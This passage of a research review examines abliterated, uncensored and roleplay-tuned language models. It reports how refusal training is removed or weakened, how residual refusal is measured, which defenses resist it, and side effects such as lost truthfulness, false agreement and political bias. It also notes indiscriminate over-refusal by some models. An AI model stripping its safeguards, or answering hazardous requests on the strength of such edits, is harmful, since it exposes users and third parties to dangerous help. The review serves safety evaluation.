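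Complying with more requests is also different from tending to produce abuse. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured how often models produced hateful text in response to 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke it. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate in five of six models, and in Google's Gemma-2-2B it rose from 0.6% to 6.0%. The rate was only 0.8% for an abliterated version of the same Gemma model, but 10% for an uncensored version of Llama 2, up from 6.3% for the original. The Gemma result suggests that a model can lose its refusals without becoming much more hateful, and that harmless fine-tuning can increase hateful output more than abliteration does. Two community models are too few to show which outcome is typical.

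### Roleplay and companion models

The most direct test of roleplay training is *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to play one character. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests in AdvBench. The roleplay versions refused 74.8% on average, although the training was meant only to make them better at playing their characters.

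The average combines very different refusal rates for villains and other characters. The version that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. The training examples that the researchers had flagged as risky for Gaston were more abrasive and exaggerated in style than the rest. A model that learns to talk like a murderer may also learn to accept harmful requests because the character would.

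The effect also depends on the original model. The researchers trained three models on ten of the characters and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the average refusal rates before and after training.

| Original model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% → 76.4% | 91.4% → 69.3% | 95.3% → 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% → 88.2% | 91.9% → 77.1% | 92.0% → 78.6% |
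| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 89.1% | 99.7% → 92.1% |

Llama lost more than 20 points on every test, and Gemma lost six to eight. Even the Llama versions still refused about three-quarters of the requests, so this kind of training usually weakens refusals but doesn't come close to removing them, although the Freddy Krueger version is an exception.

These figures may slightly overstate the danger, because the judge model recorded only whether each response was a refusal. If a villain answers a harmful request with a threat or a joke, the response counts as a non-refusal even though it gives no practical help.

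Better roleplay does not require weaker refusals. Zhao and colleagues also tried a training method that keeps the model close to its original behavior on the examples most likely to damage its refusals. With this method Llama refused 92.5% of the AdvBench requests and played its characters about as well as with ordinary training. The KuaiRP models, which became better at refusing, also support this. What a roleplay model refuses seems to depend largely on its training data and on whether its maker tried to protect refusals.

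Companion chatbots raise a similar problem, because their makers often train them to be warm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) trained four models on several sets of about 1,400 conversations each. One set contained general empathetic dialogues, another contained emotional support conversations, and a third contained conversations with a blunt, skeptical user. The table shows how often each model then complied with 300 harmful instructions.

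| Model | Before training | Empathetic dialogues | Emotional support | Skeptical users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 84.7% | 51.3% |

The empathetic dialogues made three of the four models much more compliant. The fourth, Llama, already complied with almost everything, so its compliance could barely rise. The emotional-support set had mixed effects, and the conversations with skeptical users made all four models less compliant. The sets probably differ in more than how the users behave, so it is unclear why their effects differed. Still, the label "companion" is too broad for a buyer or regulator to use to predict what a model will refuse.

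In a separate experiment, Cheung and Yang trained a model for warmth, and it answered a request about torture by repeatedly assuring the user of its support. Samuel Hunter worries about this kind of encouragement, which here came from the warmth training rather than from any attempt to uncensor the model.

### The gap for community roleplay and adult models

Zhao and colleagues trained each model to imitate a single character, while the community roleplay models people download for erotica have to play anyone the user invents. Makers of community models may also train on far more text, include explicit material, and merge several models. The experiments are a reason to expect weaker refusals in community models, but they don't show how much weaker.

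Models labelled "adult roleplay" could be made in any of three ways, and how a model was made probably affects its response to hazardous requests more than the subject of its stories does. Roleplay models that have also had their refusals edited out, such as *Luna-SRSA-Uncensored*, should behave much like other abliterated models on these requests. Training an ordinary chat model on explicit stories will probably weaken its refusals, but it is hard to predict by how much. A base model trained directly on fiction may never have learned to refuse much.

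The community compares uncensored models on the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard. The Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd runs it and takes requests to test new models, including an "obliterated" version of Google's Gemma 4. The leaderboard is useful here because its maker treats a model's willingness to answer as separate from its knowledge or intelligence.

*Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, an undated post by the leaderboard's maker, describes planned improvements to the two measurements. The maker planned to test willingness twice, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction telling the model to be uncensored. This would be especially informative for roleplay models, because people normally run them with a long description of a character and a setting. A model might refuse a plain request but comply when given a part to play. The maker also planned to add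 questions unrelated to censorship so that the intelligence score, "I/10", would give a more accurate ranking. At that time, the maker was still typing the prompts into each model by hand.

Willingness scores can show whether removing refusals for explicit content also removes them for hazardous requests only if the two kinds of request are scored separately. For example, a model that writes any sex scene but refuses to discuss weapons could get the same combined score as one that answers half of the requests on each subject, even though the first model has lost only its refusals to write sex scenes.

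## How much refusal remains after it is supposed to be gone?

Some edited models refuse almost nothing, and others refuse about as much as they did before the edit. The share of harmful requests that an edited model still refuses is its residual refusal. When Young tried to remove refusals from ten open-weight models, this share ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%. Eight uncensored models published by others refused much less, 6.4% on average. But that average depends on how researchers recognize a refusal, because searching the same answers for stock phrases gives 22.9%.

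### The same model at both extremes

Young chose five pairs of models, each pairing an older and a newer release from the same developer. An automated tool edited every model in four or five ways, producing 42 edited versions. Each time, the tool searched for the edit that left the fewest refusals on 100 practice requests without changing the model's ordinary answers beyond a fixed limit. Young then gave all the models 972 harmful requests set aside for the test. The answers were labelled by WildGuard, a judge model built to spot refusals and harmful content.

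The table shows the share of requests that each model refused. The ranges cover all the edited versions of that model.

| Older and newer model | Older, original | Older, edited | Newer, original | Newer, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 26.6–73.8% | 89.3% | 0.6–90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% | 84.1% | 10.8–68.3% |
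| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% | 4.7–52.6% | 88.5% | 18.0–73.8% |

The highest and lowest refusal rates in the study both come from edited versions of Google's Gemma-4-31B. One edit left the model refusing 90.1% of the requests, slightly more than the original, and another left it refusing 0.6%. Someone who had tried only the first edit might have wrongly concluded that the model's refusals could not be removed.

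The original models didn't refuse every request either, so an edited model's refusal rate is hard to interpret without the original's. One edited version of the older Mistral model and one of the older OLMo model each refused about 33% of the requests. That was 59% of the original Mistral model's rate but 40% of the original OLMo model's.

### Newer models are not always harder to edit

Young's results don't support a general rule that ordinary abliteration works less well on newer models. Young was testing a report by Weidmann, who made Heretic, that it works easily on older models but often fails on the latest ones. If that were true in general, it would suggest that safety training is becoming harder to remove.

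After edits that suppress refusal directions, the newer OLMo model refused 37 percentage points more than the older one on average. The newer model refused 11 points more in the larger Qwen pair and 5 points more in the Gemma pair, but 1 point less in the Mistral pair. After an edit that doesn't look for a direction, the newer model refused 34 points more in the larger Qwen pair but 26 points less in the Gemma pair. None of the four larger pairs had a newer model that refused more after every kind of edit.

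Some of the newer models also refused more before editing. The newer Mistral model originally refused 18 points more than the older one, but the two refused about equally after editing, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the small Qwen pair, the newer model refused 17 points more after the direction-based edits, but it had refused 16 points more before them. The original OLMo models differed by less than one point, so that pair is the best evidence that a newer release can be harder to edit.

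The amount of refusal that remains also depends on which requests are tested. Of the 972 requests, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 came from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had helped compile. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older model's on the code requests, but 7 points lower on the public sets. Which Gemma model appears harder to edit therefore depends on the source of the requests. The newer OLMo model refused more often than the older one on both sources, by 45 points on the public sets and 5 points on the code requests.

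Developers can also train their newer models on public test sets. This would make a model refuse more of the test requests without making its refusals harder to remove in general.

Chance also affects how much refusal remains. Young repeated all ten edits of the small Qwen pair, changing mainly the random choices the tool made while searching. Residual refusal changed for every edit, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After one kind of edit, the newer small model refused 14 points more than the older one in the first run, but the difference disappeared in the repeat.

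The larger models were edited only once each, so nobody knows how much their results would vary if the edits were repeated. If they vary as much as the small models' results, 11 of the 16 differences between older and newer large models could be due to chance. Young estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than both estimates. One edit and one run are therefore weak evidence that a new model "resists abliteration".

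### Public releases refuse less

The eight public releases were other people's edits of five of the models that Young also edited. Their average refusal rate was 6.4%, well below the 31.5% average for Young's 42 versions. Four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same model. The rate for Qwen3.8-27B was 1.4% in the public release and 14.0% in Young's best version, and for Olmo-3.1-32B the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%.

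One likely reason is that Young limited how much an edit could change a model's ordinary answers, and the makers of the public releases had changed theirs more. Those makers could also try many edits and publish only the best. Someone who downloads an uncensored model will therefore probably get one that refuses less than Young's averages suggest, although eight releases are too few to estimate how much less.

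One of the eight, another version of Qwen3.8-27B, refused 26.4% of the requests. It accounted for about half of all the refusals in the group, and the other seven averaged about 3.5%. Its publisher reports 0 refusals in 100 requests. That figure comes from counting refusal phrases in replies to the editing tool's own test requests, so it may well be accurate, but it didn't predict how the model would behave on other requests.

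### Why two counts of the same answers disagree

Suppose someone asks an edited model how to remove a wasp nest from a shed. The model gives six steps and ends with "I cannot recommend this if you are allergic to stings." A search for the phrase "I cannot" counts this answer as a refusal. A judge model that evaluates the whole answer should count it as compliance, because it includes the instructions.

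The table shows this answer with four other invented replies to the same question.

| Reply | Type | Phrase search | Judge model | Help for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I cannot help with that." | Outright refusal | Refusal | Refusal | None |
| "Wasps are fascinating. Would you like to hear about their life cycle?" | Deflection | Compliance | Probably refusal | None |
| Six correct steps, then the allergy warning | Answer with a disclaimer | Refusal | Compliance | Full |
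| "I cannot go into detail, but people usually do it after dark." | Hedged partial answer | Refusal | Either | Some |
| "Paint the nest blue and wait for spring." | Useless compliance | Compliance | Compliance | None |

The eight public releases gave 7,776 answers in total. The phrase search flagged about 1,780 of them as refusals, but WildGuard classified 1,475 of those, or about five in six, as non-refusals. The search also missed 192 answers that WildGuard classified as refusals.

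Disclaimers in long answers explain much of the gap. For Young's own edited models, the phrase search gave a refusal rate 18 percentage points higher than WildGuard's among answers that reached the study's length limit, but about 1 point lower among answers that ended before it. The Swiss court's abliterated Llama model also kept about two-thirds of its warnings, a larger share than it kept of its refusals.

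Heretic counts refusals by reading only the start of each answer, which avoids the late disclaimers. Over the first 100 tokens, the phrase search and WildGuard gave almost the same average for the 42 edited models. But they differed by an average of 7 points on individual models, and neither was consistently higher. The version of Gemma-4-31B that refused 0.6% of requests by WildGuard's count had 28 refusals in 100 by Heretic's phrase count, although the two tests used different requests.

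The phrase search over the full answer and WildGuard disagreed on 8% of the answers from the original models and 28% of those from the edited ones. A phrase search that works well on an ordinary model may therefore work badly on an uncensored one.

Phrase searches can also overcount or undercount refusals by ordinary models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

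Judge models are probably better than phrase searches at counting refusals, but the evidence for edited models is limited. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had two people label 200 answers from original and edited models, and the two agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human counts (1 would be a perfect match), compared with about 0.75 for a phrase search. The phrase search tended to overcount refusals because of disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers. This was a small test, though, because all 200 answers were replies to the same ten prompts.

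Some judges were much worse. Qwen3 labelled nearly all the answers to harmful requests as refusals, including many that ChatGPT-5 counted as compliance. Anyone who used only Qwen3 as a judge could have concluded that the edits had almost no effect.

No human checked the labels in Young's study. WildGuard agreed well with a second judge model, but the two models could be making the same mistakes. Neither figure is exact, but the 6.4% figure for the public releases is a more believable measure of outright refusal than 22.9%, because the method behind it is less likely to count a warning as a refusal.

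### An answer that isn't a refusal may not be harmful

An edited model can also give a harmless answer to a harmful request without refusing it. It may correct a false assumption, give general advice or misunderstand the question. Young therefore used two classifiers to check the answers for harmful content. In the four larger pairs, the classifier that comes with the HarmBench test set labelled 75.1% of the answers that weren't refusals as harmful, and WildGuard labelled 55.8% as harmful.

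The table applies these figures to all the requests, using WildGuard's count of refusals in both columns.

| Outcome | Harm judged by HarmBench classifier | Harm judged by WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 32% | 32% |
| Answered, labelled harmful | 51% | 38% |
| Answered, not labelled harmful | 17% | 30% |

The edited models refused about a third of the requests, but that doesn't mean they gave harmful help with the rest. The true share of requests that got harmful help could be higher than either judge's figure, because about two-thirds of the non-refused answers in the whole study were cut off at the length limit, and a judge may miss harm in an unfinished answer. It could also be lower, because the judges read the answers but didn't test whether the instructions would work. At most 0.6% of any model's answers were gibberish, but a fluent answer can still be wrong.

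Refusal rates also don't show how often models hedge their answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 ordinary models on 141 requests for help designing proteins. The requests came in groups of three that asked for the same kind of task but differed in how dangerous the protein's source was. Three judge models sorted each answer into one of five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as answering a different question), direct refusal, or no usable response.

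Three of the models had almost the same rate of direct refusal on the riskiest requests, but they behaved very differently.

| Model | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.8% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5 | 78.3% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The three models directly refused at about the same rate, but Gemini usually left something substantial out, while the other two usually answered in full. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the riskiest requests but gave partial help with at least a tenth of them.

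The judges linked only about a third of these nine models' partial answers to a safety concern. In the rest, the model may have lacked information or been unable to do the whole task. A partial answer from an uncensored model is therefore not enough to show that some of its safety training remains.

Weidener and colleagues also show that a model with a high refusal rate may be refusing indiscriminately. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the riskiest requests but also 92% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was much more selective, refusing 82% of the riskiest requests and only 3% of the harmless ones.

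Some ordinary models had almost no refusals to remove in this subject. The researchers wrote 15 extra requests that any safe model should refuse and gave each one to every model five times. Llama 3.3 70B refused only once in 75 attempts. It refused most of the HarmBench requests in the Swiss court's study, so how often a model refuses in one test is a poor guide to how often it will refuse in another. If an abliterated Llama model helps with such protein tasks, the abliteration may have had little to do with it.

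### Safety built in from the start

In safety pretraining, developers try to make the base model safe while it is still learning from text, before the usual refusal training. They can filter out unsafe text, rewrite it as educational or cautionary material, tag harmful passages, and include conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. They hope safety will then depend on many things the model has learned, so that no single edit can remove it.

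Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on six small models, each with 1.7 billion weights, that differed in which of these measures their developers had used. For comparison, the researchers also tested four ordinary models. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. They suppressed the refusal signal while the models were running, which has a similar effect to abliteration but leaves the stored weights unchanged.

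The model trained with all the measures together lost the fewest refusals and still refused most of the harmful requests after the edit. The model trained on filtered and rewritten text alone refused more harmful requests than any other before the edit, but it lost many of those refusals. A model can therefore look very safe in an ordinary test and still lose its refusals easily.

The paper also concludes that training on refusals alone is fragile. That may be true, but none of the six models used refusal training as its only safety measure. The model that came closest combined it with filtered and rewritten text, and held up fairly well.

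Filtering out unsafe text without adding anything in its place may even make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced these models, found this effect after further training on harmless mathematics problems. A model that has never seen dangerous material may not have learned how to respond to a request for it. With all the measures combined, harmful requests in the same test succeeded 20.0% of the time, the lowest rate in the study.

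These results are encouraging, but they come from very small models, and Agnihotri and colleagues used the same kind of edit on all of them. A different edit might have removed more refusals. In the same experiment, an ordinary Qwen3 model lost no refusals, and Young's results for Gemma-4-31B show that one failed edit can be misleading. Nobody has yet shown that safety pretraining protects a large model against someone who keeps trying to remove its refusals.

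Other defenses have had mixed results. According to Young's review, Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the answer. Abliteration then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for unprotected models. But Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that defenses designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning did little against abliteration. When they tried many edits of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best, the attack succeeded 79–98% of the time against the defended versions and 99% against the undefended one.

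### How much protection the remaining refusals give

Residual refusal shows how well one attempt at removal worked, but not how well the model would withstand a better attempt, so Young calls the study's figures "an upper bound, not a floor". A developer who edits a new model once and finds that it still refuses 60% of harmful requests has learned only that one edit failed. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI successfully tampered with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

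Each model in Young's study answered each request only once, but a real user can reword a question or ask for the missing part of a partial answer. A refusal rate based on single answers will therefore overstate how often a persistent user gets no help.

A single refusal rate, like a combined willingness score, can also hide which requests a model still refuses. In Young's study, many edited models refused none of the 200 requests for malicious code, though some of them still refused requests from the public test sets. The requests a model still refuses aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones.

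A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because it measures only the model's willingness to answer. If the original model rarely refused, a low rate may not even show that the edit changed anything.

The remaining refusals are a small obstacle for a casual user. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B still refuses 26.4% of harmful requests, but the user can download another version that refuses 1.4%.

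## What else changes in the model?

Careful abliteration leaves most of a model's measured knowledge and reasoning intact, but it often makes the model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. It can also change behavior with no obvious link to refusal, such as how optimistic the model's answers about share prices are. Clumsy edits do much more damage, and many people download some of the resulting models.

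### General ability

Most studies of side effects rely on a few benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take several steps. TruthfulQA asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as what happens to chewing gum if you swallow it. (It passes through you, and doesn't take seven years to digest.)

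An abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with more than 200,000 downloads shows the usual pattern. In a June 2026 test, it scored 0.66 percentage points below the original on MMLU, which may be due to chance. Its two TruthfulQA scores, which come from two ways of marking the same questions, fell by 5.75 and 6.87 points. Wuhrmann and colleagues got almost the same result with the Llama model they edited for the Swiss court.

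The table compares these results with two larger surveys, *Gemma 4 12B Unified* and *Gemma 4 E4B*, by Abliterlitics, an open-source project that tests altered models against their originals. Both surveys cover versions of Google models that other people had published.

| Altered model | Change in academic knowledge | Change in TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B, one popular release | −0.66 (MMLU) | −5.75 and −6.87 |
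| Llama 3.3 70B, Swiss court | −0.7 (MMLU) | −7.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 12 releases | 0.0 to −22.4 (MMLU-Pro) | −1.6 to −17.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 23 releases | +0.3 to −12.5 (MMLU-Pro) | −0.3 to −15.7 |

All 35 Gemma releases scored lower than their originals on TruthfulQA. The results for academic knowledge varied much more. Seven of the 12 larger Gemma releases lost two points or less on MMLU-Pro, and the other five lost between 4.9 and 22.4. The most downloaded of the 23 smaller releases was also one of the most damaged, so a high download count doesn't show that a release was carefully edited.

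Mathematics scores vary even more. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, both in the same model, Yi-1.5-9B. The gain is within the benchmark's margin of error, but the loss is far outside it. The study covers 16 models but has before-and-after scores for only three, each edited with three different tools. The other seven changes were all smaller than one point, except for a loss of 4.47 points.

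Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. This is possible, although the same model kept its mathematics score when Young used the other two tools. Those tools may have done less harm because they removed less refusal, but Young measured remaining refusals only for the tool that caused the large loss.

Some of the lost points may come from unfinished answers rather than worse mathematics. Gemma 4 12B reasons at length before it answers, and sometimes goes in circles until it runs out of space. The original did this on 7.6% of the GSM8K problems, and the worst release did it on 38.2%. That release's score fell by 28.8 points overall but by only 2.7 points on the problems it finished. Abliterlitics concludes that the edits mostly damaged the stability of the model's reasoning, not its mathematical ability. This is probably too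 generous, because the unfinished problems are likely to be harder than average, so excluding them raises the score, and the user still gets no answer to them.

Formatting can have a similar effect. One release of the smaller Gemma model scored 60.4% when answers had to follow the benchmark's format, but 81.0% when any correct final number counted. Young's study also required an exact format, so formatting could account for part of the 18.81-point loss.

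Most of the 23 smaller Gemma releases did better than the original on GSM8K, by up to about two points. The seven that did worse lost between 3.6 and 26.5 points, and at least three of those had gone through further training. One of these three, an abliterated model with added roleplay training, lost 6.8 points in mathematics and 5.7 on MMLU-Pro but gained 5.6 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Two releases trained on other models' reasoning gained about as much on HellaSwag, so the gain may not come from the roleplay fiction. The result still supports the earlier guess that further training changes a model's abilities more than a small edit does.

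Abliterlitics also examined a Reddit user's claim that one popular family of edits leaves models "socially lobotomized". The 12 larger Gemma releases lost at most 2.6 points on average across tests of everyday common sense, even when their academic scores fell much further. But one otherwise healthy release lost 16.9 points on detecting sarcasm. None of these tests involves writing dialogue, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an edited model plays a character.

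### Why do TruthfulQA scores fall?

Crude editing explains little of the drop, at least for Qwen3.5-27B. *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, a blog post from June 2026, compares the popular release with a more careful edit of the same model. Its author expected about three-quarters of the popular release's loss to come from its crude method. But the careful version still lost 5.02 and 6.16 points, compared with 5.75 and 7.02 for the popular release in the same run. The careful version also refused none of 39 test requests, while the popular release refused 18%, so its smaller loss did not come from removing less refusal.

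Another possible explanation is that the edit damages the model's knowledge. The small change in MMLU counts against this. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a post from July 2026, reports a more direct test using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. On a Qwen model, the probe was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% after. But the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer to a false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The model therefore still seems to have the information but to act on it less often, though a probe can't show that the model ever used this information.

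The two posts appear to use the same edited Qwen model, so they are not independent evidence. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the July post under a rule against AI-written or AI-edited text. The measurements could still be correct, but probably few people have checked them.

In the July experiment, the effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers than when they chose between two. Judge models found a false claim in 18.6% of the original Qwen model's answers and 30.6% of the edited one's. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, and the rate for Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. Some models may therefore avoid the problem, but not all Gemma models do. All 23 releases of the newer Gemma 4 E4B did worse than the original on both written answers and multiple choice.

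The usual check for side effects would miss this drop in truthfulness. Many editing tools compare the probabilities that the original and edited models give to the next token on a set of harmless requests. By that measure, the edited Qwen model had barely changed. The check doesn't include questions with tempting false answers, so a publisher can release a less truthful model while honestly reporting that the edit changed almost nothing.

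If knowledge survives, the edit may have made the model more likely to agree with whatever a question suggests. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found something like this in Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. When Ko asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, abliteration raised the probability of a "yes" from 22% to 51%. For one wording of the question of whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it raised that probability from 42% to 60%. The two answers support opposite political positions, so a change of opinion can't easily explain both increases. But a Qwen model that Ko tested became less likely to agree with statements of Beijing's position, so greater agreeableness isn't a general result of abliteration.

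A related explanation is that correcting a user and refusing one depend partly on the same internal signal. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and a good answer has to reject that assumption, much as a refusal rejects a request. In the July experiment, when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen model replied that it has no recorded composer. The edited model confidently and wrongly named one. The user had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with, but the question rests on the assumption that the composer is known.

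This example fits the overlap explanation slightly better than general agreeableness, although accepting a question's assumption is arguably a kind of agreeableness too. Researchers could test the overlap explanation by measuring how similar a model's refusal direction is to the direction that separates true statements from false ones. If the explanation is right, the two directions should be most similar in the models that lose the most truthfulness. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

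Damaged knowledge is the least convincing of the three explanations, and the evidence can't yet distinguish between the other two. If either is right, the chemistry tutor would be less likely to correct a student's mistaken idea about lye, even if the tutor still passes its chemistry exams.

### More optimistic bets

TruthfulQA covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) instead used a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share would rise or fall, using a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about them. The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction. Two original models and their abliterated versions made 21,600 predictions.

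The table shows how the abliterated versions differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own bet | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

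Both edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals. Their confidence moved in opposite directions, though Gemma's average barely changed. Editing increased the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

The design isolates side effects well. The original models never refused the task, so the edit could not have changed the results by removing refusals. Each edited model also received exactly the same text as its original, so the news and the state of the market can't explain the difference between them. Share prices rose over the period, but the edited models were more optimistic than the originals in falling weeks too, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Predicting a share price a week ahead is close to guessing, and none of the models showed any skill at it, so a consistent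 difference is unlikely to come from better forecasting.

Fafuła calls the change "collateral damage" and rejects the idea that the edit merely released something the original held back, partly because a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both models. That argument is weaker than the rest of the study. A model can be cautious without refusing, and Arditi and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may partly represent danger. Suppressing it could make the model give less weight to the risks in an analyst's report. The extra optimism would still be a side effect, but it would come from weakened caution rather than random damage.

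The findings also cover only one task, in Polish, with models playing one role. The same publisher made both edits and hasn't fully disclosed the method. Fafuła acknowledges that the models may have become more positive in general, which would need a test outside finance to confirm. That test would also help explain the TruthfulQA results, because a more positive model might be more reluctant to correct people.

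The edited Gemma model that Fafuła tested came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded the first results and reran the model with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not hold up. Anyone comparing an uncensored model with its original could mistake a packaging fault for an effect of removing refusals. Ordinary users who download the release are affected by both the fault and the edit.

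### Political bias that remains

Some people choose uncensored models because they expect them to be free of political censorship as well. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested this on Bolt, on the Chinese-developed model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and on an abliterated version of each. The models judged pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status, written in Traditional Chinese characters (used in Taiwan), Simplified characters (used in mainland China) and English. A score of +1 means full agreement with the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and −1 means full agreement with Beijing's.

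| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Abliteration hardly changed Bolt's position, while the choice between Traditional and Simplified characters had a much larger effect. When Ko converted the Traditional text to Simplified characters without changing its content, Bolt's score fell by about half a point. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap between the two scripts. The models' training text is a likely cause. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those that mentioned Taiwan were 3.7 times as likely to use Beijing's terms if they were in Simplified rather than Traditional characters. Removing refusals probably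 wouldn't undo what a model learned from such text.

The original Qwen model refused in 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The edited version refused in none and was much better at telling accurate statements about the crackdown from false ones. But it still used the Chinese government's names for the events as if they were its own, and it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of at least 77% in all three forms. A model that no longer refuses can therefore still give answers that aren't neutral.

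A four-sentence instruction changed the edited Qwen model's position far more than the edit had, raising its score to at least +0.93 in every form. The instruction stated Taiwan's position outright, so this shows only that the model follows instructions. Ko expects an instruction with the opposite content to work too, but did not try one.

Ko's scores depend on a judgment about which answers are right, and Ko discusses this openly. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's score rose. The exact scores therefore matter less than the comparison between each model and its edited version, since both answered the same questions.

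Testing an uncensored model with only a few questions can be misleading. In Ko's pilot study, the edited Bolt model answered "yes" when Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, while the original answered "no". The larger test showed that the original had been close to undecided, so the edited model's greater tendency to say "yes" was enough to change the answer. The pilot result therefore wasn't good evidence that safety training had been hiding a bias toward Beijing.

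### What legitimate users gain

Removing refusals helps people with harmless purposes. A history student can ask the edited Qwen model about 1989 and get an answer, even if it needs checking against other sources. The edited model also replied in the user's own script more often. Of 81 questions written in Traditional Chinese characters, the original model answered 42 in Simplified characters, while the edited version answered only 12 that way.

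At the Swiss court, a grading model flagged 12.3% of the original Llama model's summaries for omitting or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. Grading models often disagreed about what counts as softening, but Wuhrmann and colleagues also read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial facts about an offense. Such an omission is more serious than a refusal because a clerk is less likely to notice it. Abliteration lowered translation quality by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

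Whether fewer refusals are worth a loss of truthfulness depends on whether the user can catch mistakes. The court's clerks have the original ruling in front of them and know the languages involved, so a less truthful model can do them little harm. Someone who asks an uncensored model for medical advice because other models refused may be unable to tell when the answer is a popular myth.

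## Do uncensored models give more effective help with hazardous tasks?

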